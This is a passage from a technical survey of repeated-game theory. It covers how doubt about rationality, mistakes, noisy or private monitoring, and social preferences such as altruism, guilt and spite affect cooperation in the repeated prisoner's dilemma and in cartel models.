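2. After Column defects, a selfish Row defects in the next round. A tit-for-tat player would never cooperate at that point, so cooperating would give Row away and also cost points.
3. Suppose n rounds remain and Column cooperated in the last one. Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect forever. If Row is the tit-for-tat player, this earns 3 a round. If not, it costs Column at most 1 compared with getting 1 in every round. On average Column therefore gains at least 2qn − 1 over mutual defection.
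4. A selfish Row who copies tit-for-tat finishes within 5 points of Column, so Row can also expect a gain that grows with n. If Row is the first to defect, Row gets at most 5 once and then 1 a round, which is a gain of only 4.

Row therefore copies tit-for-tat when enough rounds remain, which means more than 62 if q is 10% and more than 602 if q is 1%. Column may still defect now and then, but Row retaliates each time and Column ends up worse off. In any sequential equilibrium with q = 10%, defection can occur in at most 330 rounds, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose and that play near the end is very complex.

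Cooperation can arise even when Column has no doubt about Row. In one variant, Row is almost certainly selfish and Column knows it, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row plays tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling Column, and Column pretends to be fooled because doing so raises its payoff. The same thing happens if Row knows that Column knows, but Column is unsure of this. Adding more layers of knowledge, short of common knowledge, does not make the players defect in every round of a long enough game.

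The result depends on what the doubt is about. If Column suspects that Row might enjoy mutual cooperation, and everyone knows that Column doesn't enjoy it, both defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation until the last few rounds is an equilibrium, but so is defection throughout.

### Choosing the irrationality

Fudenberg and Maskin put doubt on both sides. In the running example, their Theorem 3 can use players who each have a probability ε of being a grim-trigger type, who follows that rule whatever it costs. Suppose that nobody has defected yet and n rounds remain, counting the current one. A selfish player who defects now gets at most 5 and then 1 in each later round, or n + 4 in total. A selfish player who cooperates and keeps to grim trigger gets 3n if the other is the grim-trigger type. If the other is selfish, the worst that can happen is 0 now and 1 in each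 later round, or n − 1 in total. Cooperating is better when

3nε + (n − 1)(1 − ε) > n + 4, which means n > (5 − ε)/(2ε).

For ε = 10% the right-hand side is 24.5, so selfish players cooperate as long as at least 25 rounds remain. For ε = 1% it is 249.5, so they cooperate as long as at least 250 remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, cooperation therefore lasts at least 976 rounds in the first case and 751 in the second. It may last longer, because the calculation assumes the worst about a selfish opponent. This proof only shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, whereas the result of Kreps and colleagues limits defection in every sequential equilibrium.

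If the irrational type uses Friedman's threat, the same proof works for any outcome that gives every player more than the one-shot equilibrium does. In the running example, this covers every individually rational payoff. Theorem 4 extends the result to all two-player games, including those where the one-shot equilibrium gives players more than their minmax payoff.

Take again Fudenberg and Maskin's game in which the move D harms both players, with a target of 0.1 each instead of the 1 each that they get when both play C. The proof divides the game into three phases, and in this game the irrational type can behave as follows:

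- For most of the game it follows the agreed pattern and answers any departure with one round in which both play D.
- In a single transitional round it carries out any punishment that is still due, but does not yet respond to new departures.
- In the final phase it plays C to the end, unless the other player departed in the transitional round. In that case it plays D to the end.

Selfish players copy this behaviour through the transitional round and then play C. A selfish player who departs in the transitional round gains 1, but if the opponent is irrational, which has probability ε, the player loses 1 in every round of the final phase. A final phase of 11 rounds is long enough to deter this when ε is 10%, and 101 rounds is long enough when ε is 1%. Earlier departures lead to a round of mutual D, as in the infinitely repeated game. Since the last two phases have a fixed length, the average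 payoff approaches 0.1 as the game gets longer.

The equilibrium requires players to conclude that anyone who departs from it in the transitional round is the irrational type. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that the theorem fails if players conclude instead that the person is rational. To justify the inference of irrationality, they give a version in which the irrational type sometimes moves at random in that phase, so that only an irrational player would ever depart.

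Fudenberg and Maskin suggested that one could still judge equilibria by how plausible the irrationality behind them is. Benoît and Krishna showed in 1996 that this doesn't work in general, because a single type, a player who is completely indifferent about what happens, can support every outcome. Such a player has no reason to refuse any role, so an equilibrium can assign them any threat required to sustain the outcome.

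### Common interests and short memories

Aumann and Sylvain Sorin admired the result of Kreps and colleagues but had a related complaint, that "tit-for-tat is the input to the theorem as well as the output". In *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (1989), they looked for a model in which cooperation follows from a broad range of possible irrational types.

In a two-player game of common interest, one outcome is better for both players than every other. In a simple example, the players get 2 each if both choose the first move, 1 each if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Repetition alone doesn't guarantee the best outcome, because it is also an equilibrium for both players to choose the second move forever. Aumann and Sorin let each player suspect, with small probability, that the other is an automaton whose moves depend only on its opponent's last few moves. The suspicion must give some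 probability to every automaton that always makes the same move. If the game is long enough, or the players are patient enough, there are equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and all of them give payoffs close to those of the best outcome.

The proof is by contradiction. If an equilibrium gave much less than 2 each, one player could pretend to be an automaton that always chooses the first move. The other would experiment to find out which automaton they faced, discover that the first move was the best reply, and choose it from then on. The pretender would gain, so the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium. Short memory matters because an automaton with a long memory might punish one experiment forever, and a cautious player would then never experiment.

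The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because each player gets more from exploiting the other than from mutual cooperation. Aumann and Sorin say that games with several efficient outcomes generally have no equilibria without randomizing. The result also fails for equilibria with randomizing, even in a game that pays both players 1 for one pair of moves and nothing for any other pair.

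### A few bad apples

In each of these results, doubt helped the players reach outcomes they couldn't otherwise count on. It does the opposite in the setting Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) studied in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*. A large group plays the prisoner's dilemma without a known last round, and in every round the players meet in random pairs without learning whom they have met. If everyone is rational and patient enough, the group can cooperate through contagion, in which anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everybody. The paper then assumes that some players are commitment types who always defect, and that nobody knows how many there are.

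A rational player can copy the commitment type by always defecting. If n others are committed to defecting, the group then behaves as it would with n + 1 committed defectors. When the number of committed players is uncertain, n and n + 1 are almost equally likely, so copying hardly changes the behaviour the player can expect from the group. But defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating in the same round, by 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector in the running example. In equilibrium, copying the commitment type can't give a higher payoff than the equilibrium strategy, so rational players must already defect almost all the time.

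Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem limits the average payoff for every δ. Suppose each player in the running example has an independent 10% chance of being committed to defection. The average payoff can then be at most about 1.7 in a group of 1,000, 1.2 in a group of 10,000 and 1.02 in a group of a million, compared with 1 if everyone always defects. The limit depends on the expected number of committed defectors, so it can matter even when their share of the group is tiny. In a very large group, it starts to rule out an average of 3 when that number reaches about 13. The limit restricts nothing if the number of committed defectors is predictable in certain ways. If everyone knew it was even, for instance, one extra defector would be detectable.

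These results differ from the two-player ones because selfish players gain by imitating different types. When Row copies tit-for-tat, Column notices and responds by cooperating, which benefits Row. When one member of a large anonymous group copies a defector, hardly anyone else changes what they do, and the imitator keeps the extra points. Doubt about rationality also has a different effect. Selfish players with a known last round have no threats near the end, so it helps them if an opponent might retaliate even at a loss. Players in an endless game already have threats, but in the anonymous group they can't tell a rational player who has started to cheat from a committed defector who was always there. If they punish every defection, the punishment never stops, and if they tolerate some, rational players can cheat without being punished. A few tit-for-tat players in the group would not change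 this much. If 10% of players were committed to one rule or another, and the number who always defect remained uncertain, the limit in the running example would rise by at most 0.3.

The argument depends on anonymity. If players recognise their partners, each pair can play its own game of grim trigger, and committed defectors spoil only their own relationships. This takes more patience in larger groups, because the same two people meet less often. In the running example, the critical discount factor for a group of N is 1 − 1/N, which is 1/2 for two players and 0.999 for a thousand. But recognition is not always enough. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022), Sugaya and Wolitzky consider large groups that fund a public good through voluntary contributions, where some members may be committed to giving nothing. Penalties for people who don't contribute can sustain contributions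 in these groups, but monetary rewards for those who do cannot.

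## Proofs in which players make mistakes or misread each other

The strategies so far treat every defection as deliberate and depend on everyone seeing it. Two kinds of error break these assumptions. In an execution error, a player does something other than what they intended, as when a clerk posts the wrong price, and everyone sees the result. In a perception error, a player does what they intended but another player misreads it. After an execution error, the players still agree about what happened, even if the others can't tell it was an accident. After a perception error, they remember different histories without knowing it.

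### What a 1% slip does

Suppose each player in the running example has a 1% chance in every round of making the opposite move to the one they intended. Two grim-trigger players get through a round without a slip with probability 0.99² = 0.9801, so they cooperate for about 50 rounds on average. After that they defect forever, apart from further slips, and each earn about 1.03 a round. More patient players have a lower average discounted payoff, 2.69 when δ = 0.9 but 1.69 when δ = 0.99, because they give more weight to the long stretch of defection.

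Two tit-for-tat players do better, but a slip still lowers their payoffs a lot. After an accidental defection they take turns defecting. The next slip is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both players defecting, and a slip during mutual defection starts the alternation again. Over a very long game the pair therefore spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four cells of the table, and the average payoff is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Rarer slips only delay this decline. The average payoff falls to about 2.4 by round 100 with a 1% slip rate, and takes about ten times as long to fall that far with a 0.1% rate. Misreadings at the same rates have the same effect, since a tit-for-tat player who misreads a move copies the wrong one.

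### Forgiving strategies

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability g. If g is too high, the other player can exploit it. A player who defects once gains 2, then loses 3 if the other retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g, so defecting isn't worthwhile as long as 2 ≤ 3δ(1 − g). Very patient players can therefore forgive up to a third of defections. At that rate a run of defections lasts three rounds on average, and two players who slip 1% of the time earn 2.97 each. The strategy is still not quite an equilibrium. After a round in which both defected, each player would do better to cooperate for certain, because a player who defects gains at most 4/3 in that round and loses at least 2 in the next.

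Players using contrite tit-for-tat keep track of who is at fault. A player who has defected without cause accepts one retaliation without defecting in return, and then both return to cooperation. This is the one-round penance supported by Farrell and Maskin's argument about renegotiation, so contrite tit-for-tat is an equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3 and slips are rare.

Win-stay lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and defects otherwise. After a slip, both players defect once and then cooperate again. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, recommends it for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. In that game, a player gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2δ in the round of mutual defection that follows, so the strategy works when δ is at least 1/2. In the running example, a player who defects gains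 2 and loses 2δ, so the strategy fails at every δ below 1. Two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter defection when δ is at least about 0.62 if slips are rare, or about 0.64 if players slip 1% of the time.

| Strategy | Long-run average with 1% slips | Recovers from a misreading? | Lowest δ when slips are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | No | 0.50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | No | None |
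| Two rounds of mutual defection | 2.91 | No | 0.62 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | Yes | None below 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 2.97 | Yes | None |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | No | 0.67 |

Contrite tit-for-tat does best against slips but can't recover from a misreading. If Row wrongly believes that Column defected, Row retaliates, thinking this is justified. Column sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates too, and they take turns punishing each other, each believing the other is at fault. Two-round punishments also fail, because Row starts punishing one round before Column does, and the players repeat a cycle in which each gets payoffs of 5, 1 and 0. Win-stay lose-shift recovers after a misreading. Row defects alone in the next round, both defect in the round after that because their moves differed, and then both cooperate.

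### How mistakes can favour cooperation

Rare mistakes can also help select among equilibria. Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that if mistakes are always possible, a strategy that doesn't randomize can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative does better in a population that uses it. The strategy must be a best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Fudenberg and Maskin argued in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (1990) that such stability pushes players towards efficient outcomes.

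Maskin illustrates the argument with a wasteful strategy that cooperates and defects in alternate rounds, and defects forever if anyone breaks the pattern. Two players who use it average 2 in the running example. Without mistakes, this threat prevents any newcomer from doing better against them. But suppose slips occasionally break the pattern, and a few newcomers respond to a break by cooperating once as a signal. A newcomer cooperates from then on if the other player also cooperated in that round, and defects forever if not. Against the old strategy, the newcomer loses 1 point in one round, which makes no difference to a long-run average. Against another newcomer, it averages 3 after a break, while the old strategy would average 1. Newcomers therefore do better overall and spread.

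*Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (Bernergård, 2010) summarises the general proof, which starts from the worst position a strategy can lead to. Such a position exists because Fudenberg and Maskin allow only strategies that a machine with finitely many states could follow. If the players could get a higher total payoff from that position, a newcomer could copy the strategy everywhere else, signal there and gain. So even the worst position must lead to an outcome with the highest possible total. In the running example, mutual cooperation is the only such outcome, so a stable strategy must average 3. Two-round punishments meet this condition because the long-run average returns to 3 after every slip, but grim trigger does not.

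In other games the result is weaker. Maskin describes one in which the players settle on 2 each, although other outcomes would give them 5 in total. What keeps them there is the threat of a permanent outcome that gives the offender 1 and the other player 4. That punishment wastes none of the 5 available, so a newcomer cannot gain by signalling after a mistake.

The proof assumes that players are perfectly patient and that mistakes are so rare that payoffs after a mistake only break ties. Maskin reports that he and Fudenberg later extended it to players who are slightly impatient and make mistakes with a small positive probability. In *Culture, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* (2010) he used the same argument with misreadings in place of slips. The argument is less secure there, because both players see a slip and know at the same moment that the pattern has broken, but only one of them believes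 a misreading.

### When punishment falls on the innocent

A slip that everyone sees is a simple case of public monitoring, in which all players receive the same noisy signal of what the others chose to do. In the best-known model, by Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), the signal is a market price. *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts* (Matsushima, 2002) describes the model as a cartel in which each firm chooses how much to produce without seeing what the others produce. The price falls when a firm produces too much, but also when demand is weak.

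Suppose that in the running example the players see only whether the price is high or low, and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are averages over high and low prices. The price is low with probability 10% if both cooperate and 50% if one defects. Very patient players can sustain cooperation by defecting for four rounds after a low price and then cooperating again. Three rounds would not deter defection. On average they cooperate for ten rounds and then defect for four, and each earns about 2.43 per round.

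In this equilibrium nobody ever cheats, and everyone knows that a low price was bad luck. They still have to carry out the punishment, because if they waived it, cheating would be profitable. Green and Porter used this logic to explain price wars as part of a working cartel.

Greater patience doesn't remove the waste. Let L be the total future payoff that each player loses when the price is low. Cheating gains 2 and raises the chance of a low price by 40 percentage points, so deterrence requires 0.4δL to be at least 2. Players who cooperate still lose L with probability 10% in every round, which lowers their average by 0.1δL, or at least 0.5. If the players always punish together, they can therefore average at most 2.5, whatever δ is. If the chance of a low price is p under cooperation and q after a defection, the limit is 3 − 2p/(q − p).

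Collective punishment also works badly in large groups. If 100 players each slip 1% of the time, somebody slips in about 63% of rounds.

### Partners who can't tell who shirked

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, proved that in some games no equilibrium avoids this kind of loss, even if the players can be punished unequally. In their example, two partners choose how much effort to put into a project. It succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts (up to 1), and each partner gets 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Effort a lowers a partner's payoff by qa², and neither partner sees the other's effort.

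When q = 2.8, each partner in a single round chooses an effort of about 0.18 and earns 0.27 on average. If both chose 0.36, each would earn 0.36, the highest equal payoff possible. In the repeated game, the partners' average payoff can't exceed 0.30 in any equilibrium, for any δ below 1. In the best equilibrium, which reaches this limit, each partner puts in 0.5 and a single failure ends cooperation for good. They put in more than the efficient 0.36 because at 0.5 the project always succeeds unless somebody shirks, so a failure proves that somebody did.

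Without discounting, the players could reach the efficient outcome. The set of possible payoffs jumps when δ reaches 1, as it does in the three-player matching game in which everyone gains by making the same move.

Radner and colleagues attribute the loss to the way partners must be rewarded. If a partner's effort is hidden, the others must reward that partner after success as well as punish them after failure, and the rewards and punishments have to average out to the intended payoff. When both partners' efforts are hidden, both need a reward at the same time, so the intended payoffs must leave room for both to get more, which means those payoffs can't be efficient. When only one player's effort is hidden, as with an employer and a worker, the reward can come out of the other player's share.

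### Signals that point to someone

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994), by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin, gives a condition under which the folk theorem holds again. There must be certain patterns of play in which, for any two players, a departure by one never produces the same distribution of signals as a departure by the other. No single signal has to prove who cheated, as long as Row's cheating would produce signals in different proportions from Column's over many rounds.

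The high or low price fails this test because a defection by either player makes a low price 50% likely. It would still fail if Column's defection raised that chance to only 40%. Row could produce the same 40% by defecting in three quarters of rounds, so the players couldn't tell which of them had cheated.

Now suppose the signal has three values: "fine", "Row suspected" and "Column suspected". If both players cooperate, each is suspected 10% of the time. A player who defects is suspected 50% of the time, and the other player still only 10%. The players can treat each suspicion as a debt to the other player. If each suspicion takes at least 5 points from a player in later rounds, defecting gains 2 points now and loses at least 0.4 × 5 = 2 on average, so there is no net gain. Players who cooperate are suspected equally often, so most debts cancel. To settle the rest, the player who is owed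 points defects while the other cooperates, which gives them 5 points in total instead of 6. More patient players can leave debts open longer, which makes this loss smaller, so with enough patience their average can come as close to 3 as they like.

The blog post *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010) lists three versions of the theorem. One supports any payoffs that are better for every player than a one-shot equilibrium, as Friedman's theorem does with perfect monitoring.

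### When each player sees something different

With private monitoring, each player receives a noisy signal of their own and doesn't know what the others saw. Suppose each player misreads the other's move 1% of the time, independently, and both intend to play grim trigger. If Row's signal shows a defection after the first round, Row concludes that the signal is wrong, because Row knows that Column planned to cooperate. There is a 99% chance that Column read Row's move correctly and will cooperate again. If Row now defects, Row gets 5 once and sets off mutual defection, so a patient Row ignores the signal. Column can foresee this, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter Column from defecting in the first round.

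With a public signal, both players know when a punishment begins, and each knows that the other knows. With private signals, a player has to guess from their own history what the other is about to do, and the guesses become more complicated every round. Michihiro Kandori and Matsushima, and separately Olivier Compte, got round this in 1998 by letting the players talk, though Matsushima notes that antitrust law forbids firms to do so. Tadashi Sekiguchi's 1997 solution was for players to choose at random at the start between grim trigger and always defecting. A player who sees a bad signal can then suspect that the other chose to defect from the start, and so has a reason to act on it.

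Ely and Välimäki avoided the guessing in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, first circulated in 1999. Each player randomizes so that the other gets the same payoff from cooperating and from defecting. Both moves are then equally good, so neither player needs a belief about what the other has seen. In the running example with δ = 0.9, Column could do this as follows.

| What happened in the last round | Chance that Column cooperates next |
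|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 |
| Column cooperated and Row defected | 7/9 |
| Column defected and Row cooperated | 2/9 |
| Both defected | 1/9 |

When Column is about to cooperate, Row averages exactly 3 from then on, whatever Row does. If Row defects, for instance, Row gets 5 now and expects an average of 25/9 afterwards, and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 25/9 = 3. When Column is about to defect, Row averages 2 whatever Row does. Row is therefore willing to use the same strategy, which makes Column indifferent too. If the players misread each other 1% of the time, slightly different probabilities keep them indifferent, and two players who start by cooperating average 2.98. Ely and Välimäki proved that when players are patient and the signals are accurate enough, strategies of this kind can support any individually rational payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

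*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) generalised the idea. An equilibrium is belief-free if each player's plan remains optimal after every private history, whatever the player believes about what the others have seen. In most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, these equilibria can't produce all the payoffs in the folk theorem, even as the noise vanishes. The indifference is also a weakness, because a player has no positive reason to randomize in exactly the right way. Someone who always cooperates would do just as well against these strategies and could spread through a population.

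When signals are far from accurate, players can pool the evidence of many rounds. Matsushima describes review strategies, which divide the game into long phases. Each player counts how often some suspicious event occurs in a phase, and is likely to punish in the next phase if the count is too high. By the law of large numbers, a player who cooperates will almost always pass a long enough review. But if the signals are correlated, a player can infer from their own signals that they are probably failing, and then has no reason to go on cooperating. To avoid this, Matsushima has players count an event whose probability doesn't depend on shocks, such as a recession, that affect both players' signals. Such an event almost always exists if each player can receive enough different signals. Matsushima showed that two patient firms can sustain full collusion even if each sees only its own sales and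 they never communicate, whereas the economist George Stigler had argued in 1964 that secret price cuts would undermine cartels.

*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) proved the general two-player result. If each player can receive enough different signals, the folk theorem holds for almost every way signals can depend on moves, even without talk or a public lottery. Sugaya's players also use long reviews, and they communicate through their moves to coordinate punishments.

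### Testing before punishing

Most of these proofs establish that an equilibrium exists without giving players a rule they could easily follow. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, offer rules based on statistical tests like those auditors and anti-doping agencies use. Players agree to randomize, for example by cooperating with 90% probability in each round, and see each other's moves but not the probabilities behind them. When the evidence that a player has deviated becomes strong enough, everyone switches permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

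In one version, each player has a running score that starts at 1. After every round, the others multiply the score by how often the player has made the move they just made, with some smoothing, and divide by that move's agreed probability. If the player sticks to the agreed probabilities, the score doesn't grow on average. With two players, punishing when a score reaches 40 keeps the chance of ever punishing without cause to at most 5%.

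Suppose Row has agreed to defect in 10% of rounds but defects in every round. Row's score rises to 5, 33 and 250, so Row gets away with it for three rounds. If Row defects in 20% of rounds instead, evidence builds up slowly and detection takes roughly 140 rounds, during which Row gains about 0.19 a round. Deterring cheats requires more patience when detection is slow. If detection takes τ rounds on average, δ^τ has to be as high as δ would have to be if the others noticed at once.

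This test protects only against cheats who use the same mixture in every round. A player with a long, clean record could defect for some time before the score changed noticeably, so the threat isn't credible after every history, and the equilibrium is Nash but not subgame-perfect. Capitaine and colleagues therefore propose a second version that divides the game into batches of rounds and tests each batch separately, so that a good record can't hide later cheating. This version handles every kind of deviation and comes close to subgame perfection, except after some unlikely histories. However, with probability 1, honest players who randomize will eventually fail a test by bad luck and punish each other forever. This happens late enough that it reduces patient players' average payoffs only slightly.

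The guarantees also require extremely patient players. In the running example, suppose the players want to come within about half a point of the target payoffs and to limit any player's gain from departing to the same amount. The formula for the second version gives batches of about 1.1 million rounds, and δ has to be within about six billionths of 1. Shorter batches may well work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

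### What the players still have to know

The three-valued signal works because the players know that honest play brings suspicion 10% of the time and defection brings it 50% of the time. If they are wrong about these rates, they may set the debts too low to deter anyone. The belief-free strategy also requires them to know δ exactly. Column should forgive a defection with probability 7/9 when δ = 0.9 but 17/19 when δ = 0.95, because otherwise Row would not be indifferent. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* applies a stricter test that rules out this kind of tuning and leaves only defection when private signals are independent. Under the same test, with public signals and no lottery, players in almost all games can randomize only when they are playing a one-shot equilibrium, which rules out many of the equilibria in the usual proofs.

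Other results require players to know less about the errors. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, proved a folk theorem for players who are unsure about both the payoffs and how the public signals depend on their moves. Their equilibria remain equilibria whichever possibility turns out to be true. Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020), in *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, proved a folk theorem for players who learn about their situation from noisy private signals. In both cases the players still start with a correct list of the possibilities.

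Patience can partly make up for poor information, but a high δ alone doesn't guarantee cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit on the strength of players' incentives that depends on δ, the precision of the signals and how much payoffs vary in equilibrium. If two firms check each other's sales every day instead of every month, δ between rounds is closer to 1, but a day's sales reveal much less about whether the other firm has cut its price.

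## Models in which players care about fairness or act from spite

The players in the previous proofs may make mistakes or misread each other, but each cares only about their own payoff. Economists use the term social preferences for any concern with what other players get, including altruism, dislike of inequality, the wish to return kindness or harm, and spite. The simplest models include this concern in the payoffs in each cell of the table. A player's payoff from a round then depends only on what both players received in that round, so they are still repeating a single game, with different payoffs. The folk theorem applies to that game without a new proof, but the feasible payoffs, the minmax payoffs and the critical discount factor change.

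In this section, "money" means the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and "utility" means what a player wants once concern for the other player is included.

### Altruism and the threat to defect

Suppose each player values the other's money at a fraction α of their own. Row's utilities in the running example are then as follows.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3 + 3α | 5α |
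| Row defects | 5 | 1 + α |

Under grim trigger, a steady 3 + 3α must be worth at least as much as 5 once and 1 + α from then on:

3 + 3α ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ(1 + α), which means δ ≥ (2 − 3α)/(4 − α).

Altruism weakens the temptation to defect. Defecting on a cooperator gains a player 2 in money but costs the other 3, so a player who puts weight α on the other's money gains only 2 − 3α in utility. The critical discount factor falls from 1/2 for selfish players to 0.44 when α = 0.1 and 1/3 when α = 1/4.

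The formula holds only up to α = 1/4. Above that, a player who faces a permanent defector would rather cooperate, because cooperating gives them 5α and defecting gives them only 1 + α. Grim trigger then relies on a threat that neither player would carry out. From α = 2/3 upwards no threat is necessary, since 3 + 3α is at least 5 and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the single game. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, derived these conditions for any prisoner's dilemma. They concluded that in some games, moderately altruistic players can't sustain cooperation at any δ, although selfish players can.

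That conclusion holds only for grim trigger, the one strategy they studied. In the running example, another threat works when α is between 1/4 and 2/3. After a defection, the offender cooperates in every later round while the other player defects. This is now an equilibrium of the single game, because the offender gets 5α, which is more than the 1 + α from defecting too, and the other player gets 5, which is more than the 3 + 3α from cooperating. The threat sustains cooperation when δ is at least (2 − 3α)/(5 − 5α), which is 1/3 at α = 1/4, 1/5 at α = 1/2 and 0 at α = 2/3. So altruism never makes steady cooperation harder in this game, provided the players change the threat when necessary.

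Altruism also changes which other outcomes the folk theorem allows. At α = 1/4 the minmax payoff is 1.25, and a player whom the other exploits in every round gets exactly that. The theorem therefore no longer excludes the two triangles of outcomes that selfish players would refuse, and it allows outcomes in which Column cooperates and Row defects almost all the time. Between 1/4 and 2/3 the minmax payoff is 5α, which a player can secure by always cooperating. Permanent mutual defection pays less than this, so it can't be an equilibrium.

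In larger groups, complete altruism causes a different problem. If each of three players values everyone's money as much as their own, all three have the same utility, so punishing one of them also punishes the other two. This violates the condition that Abreu, Dutta and Smith placed on games with three or more players.

### When kindness makes cooperation harder

Altruism can also make punishment milder. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be "extremely reluctant to punish betrayals". In their example, two people each own a good that the other also wants, and each decides how much to keep.

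In a simple version, each person has one unit, and their welfare is the square root of the product of the share they keep and the share they receive. If both keep half, each has a welfare of 0.5. Selfish people who expect nothing from each other keep everything and end up with 0. Someone who keeps everything while the other still shares gets 0.71 once, and 0 afterwards if sharing then ends, so two selfish people can sustain equal sharing when δ is at least about 0.29.

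If each player values the other's welfare at a tenth of their own, they give away about 9% of their goods in the one-shot equilibrium, which raises each person's welfare from 0 to 0.29. The gain from cheating falls from 0.21 to 0.16, but the loss in each round of punishment falls much more, from 0.5 to 0.23, so the critical discount factor rises to 0.41. Alger and Weibull, who reworked Bernheim and Stark's example, likewise found that slight altruism raised the necessary patience by 40%. In the simple version, the threshold keeps rising towards 1/2 as α, the weight on the other's welfare, approaches 1, and drops to zero only when α equals 1.

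Here too the result depends on the threat. If the offender had to give everything away in every later round while the other kept everything, each would be choosing their best reply, and the threshold at α = 0.1 would be 0.26, lower than for selfish people. But families don't usually make such threats, and a return to ordinary, slightly generous behaviour seems a more natural response to betrayal. Bernheim and Stark's worry is therefore probably the better guide to families. Povey (2011), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, takes it further and argues that punishment can in turn hold back the evolution of altruism.

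### Guilt, envy and duty

In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model, people dislike inequality in both directions. A player's utility is their own money, minus a for each point by which they are behind and b for each point by which they are ahead. The weight a stands for envy and b for guilt, and the model assumes that envy is at least as strong as guilt. In the running example, defecting on a cooperator now yields 5 − 5b, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection, being equal, still yield 3 and 1. Grim trigger works when

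δ ≥ (2 − 5b)/(4 − 5b).

That is 0.43 for b = 0.1 and 1/3 for b = 0.2, and when b is at least 0.4, two such players can cooperate even in a single game. Envy does not appear in the formula because a player who defects first never falls behind. Guilt reduces the temptation to defect but, unlike altruism, doesn't weaken the threat of punishment, because players don't feel guilty about defecting against a defector.

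Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012), in *Patience or Fairness?*, describe fairness as a substitute for patience. In the running example, patience alone can't explain steady cooperation between two people at δ = 0.4, but patience together with a guilt weight of about 0.13 can. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation is compatible with any amount of guilt, so cooperation in an experiment doesn't reveal how much of it comes from concern for the other player. Experiments can test whether people who are generous in other tasks also cooperate more in repeated games.

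If players compare their payoffs round by round, envy does affect the rest of the folk theorem, ruling out many of the lopsided deals that make it so permissive. Taking turns exploiting each other then gives an average utility of (5 − 5a − 5b)/2, which is below the 1 from mutual defection when a + b is more than 0.6. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the highest utility one player can average while the other still gets at least 1 is about 3.4, compared with 4⅓ for selfish players.

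Alger and Weibull also study moralists, who give some weight κ to what they would get if the other player did the same as they do. In the running example, their threshold discount factor is (1 − 2κ)/(2 − 2κ). It falls to 1/4 at κ = 1/3, beyond which grim trigger is no longer credible. Moralists cooperate in a single game once κ reaches 1/2, whereas altruists need a weight of 2/3. In general, moralists cooperate in a single game at a lower weight than altruists if a defector would lose more from the other player also defecting (here 5 − 1 = 4) than the victim loses from the defection (here 3 − 0 = 3).

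### Spite and relative profit

A spiteful player subtracts a fraction β of the other's money from their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 − 3β, mutual defection 1 − β, and defecting on a cooperator still 5. The condition for grim trigger becomes

δ ≥ (2 + 3β)/(4 + β).

Spite makes punishment easy to believe, because a spiteful player enjoys hurting the other. But it also raises the gain from defecting to 2 + 3β and cuts the loss in each round of punishment to 2 − 2β, since the other player suffers too. The threshold is 0.56 at β = 0.1 and 0.78 at β = 0.5. At β = 1 it reaches 1 and the game becomes zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both worth 0 to each player, so no amount of patience can sustain cooperation. The folk theorem still holds, but it applies to no outcome, because none gives both players more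 than their minmax payoff.

Pay schemes can make managers act as if from spite, even without malice. Guigou and de Lamirande (2015), in *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes*, cite surveys in which 34% of 494 large American firms sampled tied managers' pay to performance relative to other firms. A manager whose pay rises with the firm's own profit and falls with a fraction θ of a rival's profit has the same objective as a spiteful player. In their model, two such managers choose how much to produce and collude by sharing the monopoly output. If either cheats, both return to the one-shot equilibrium.

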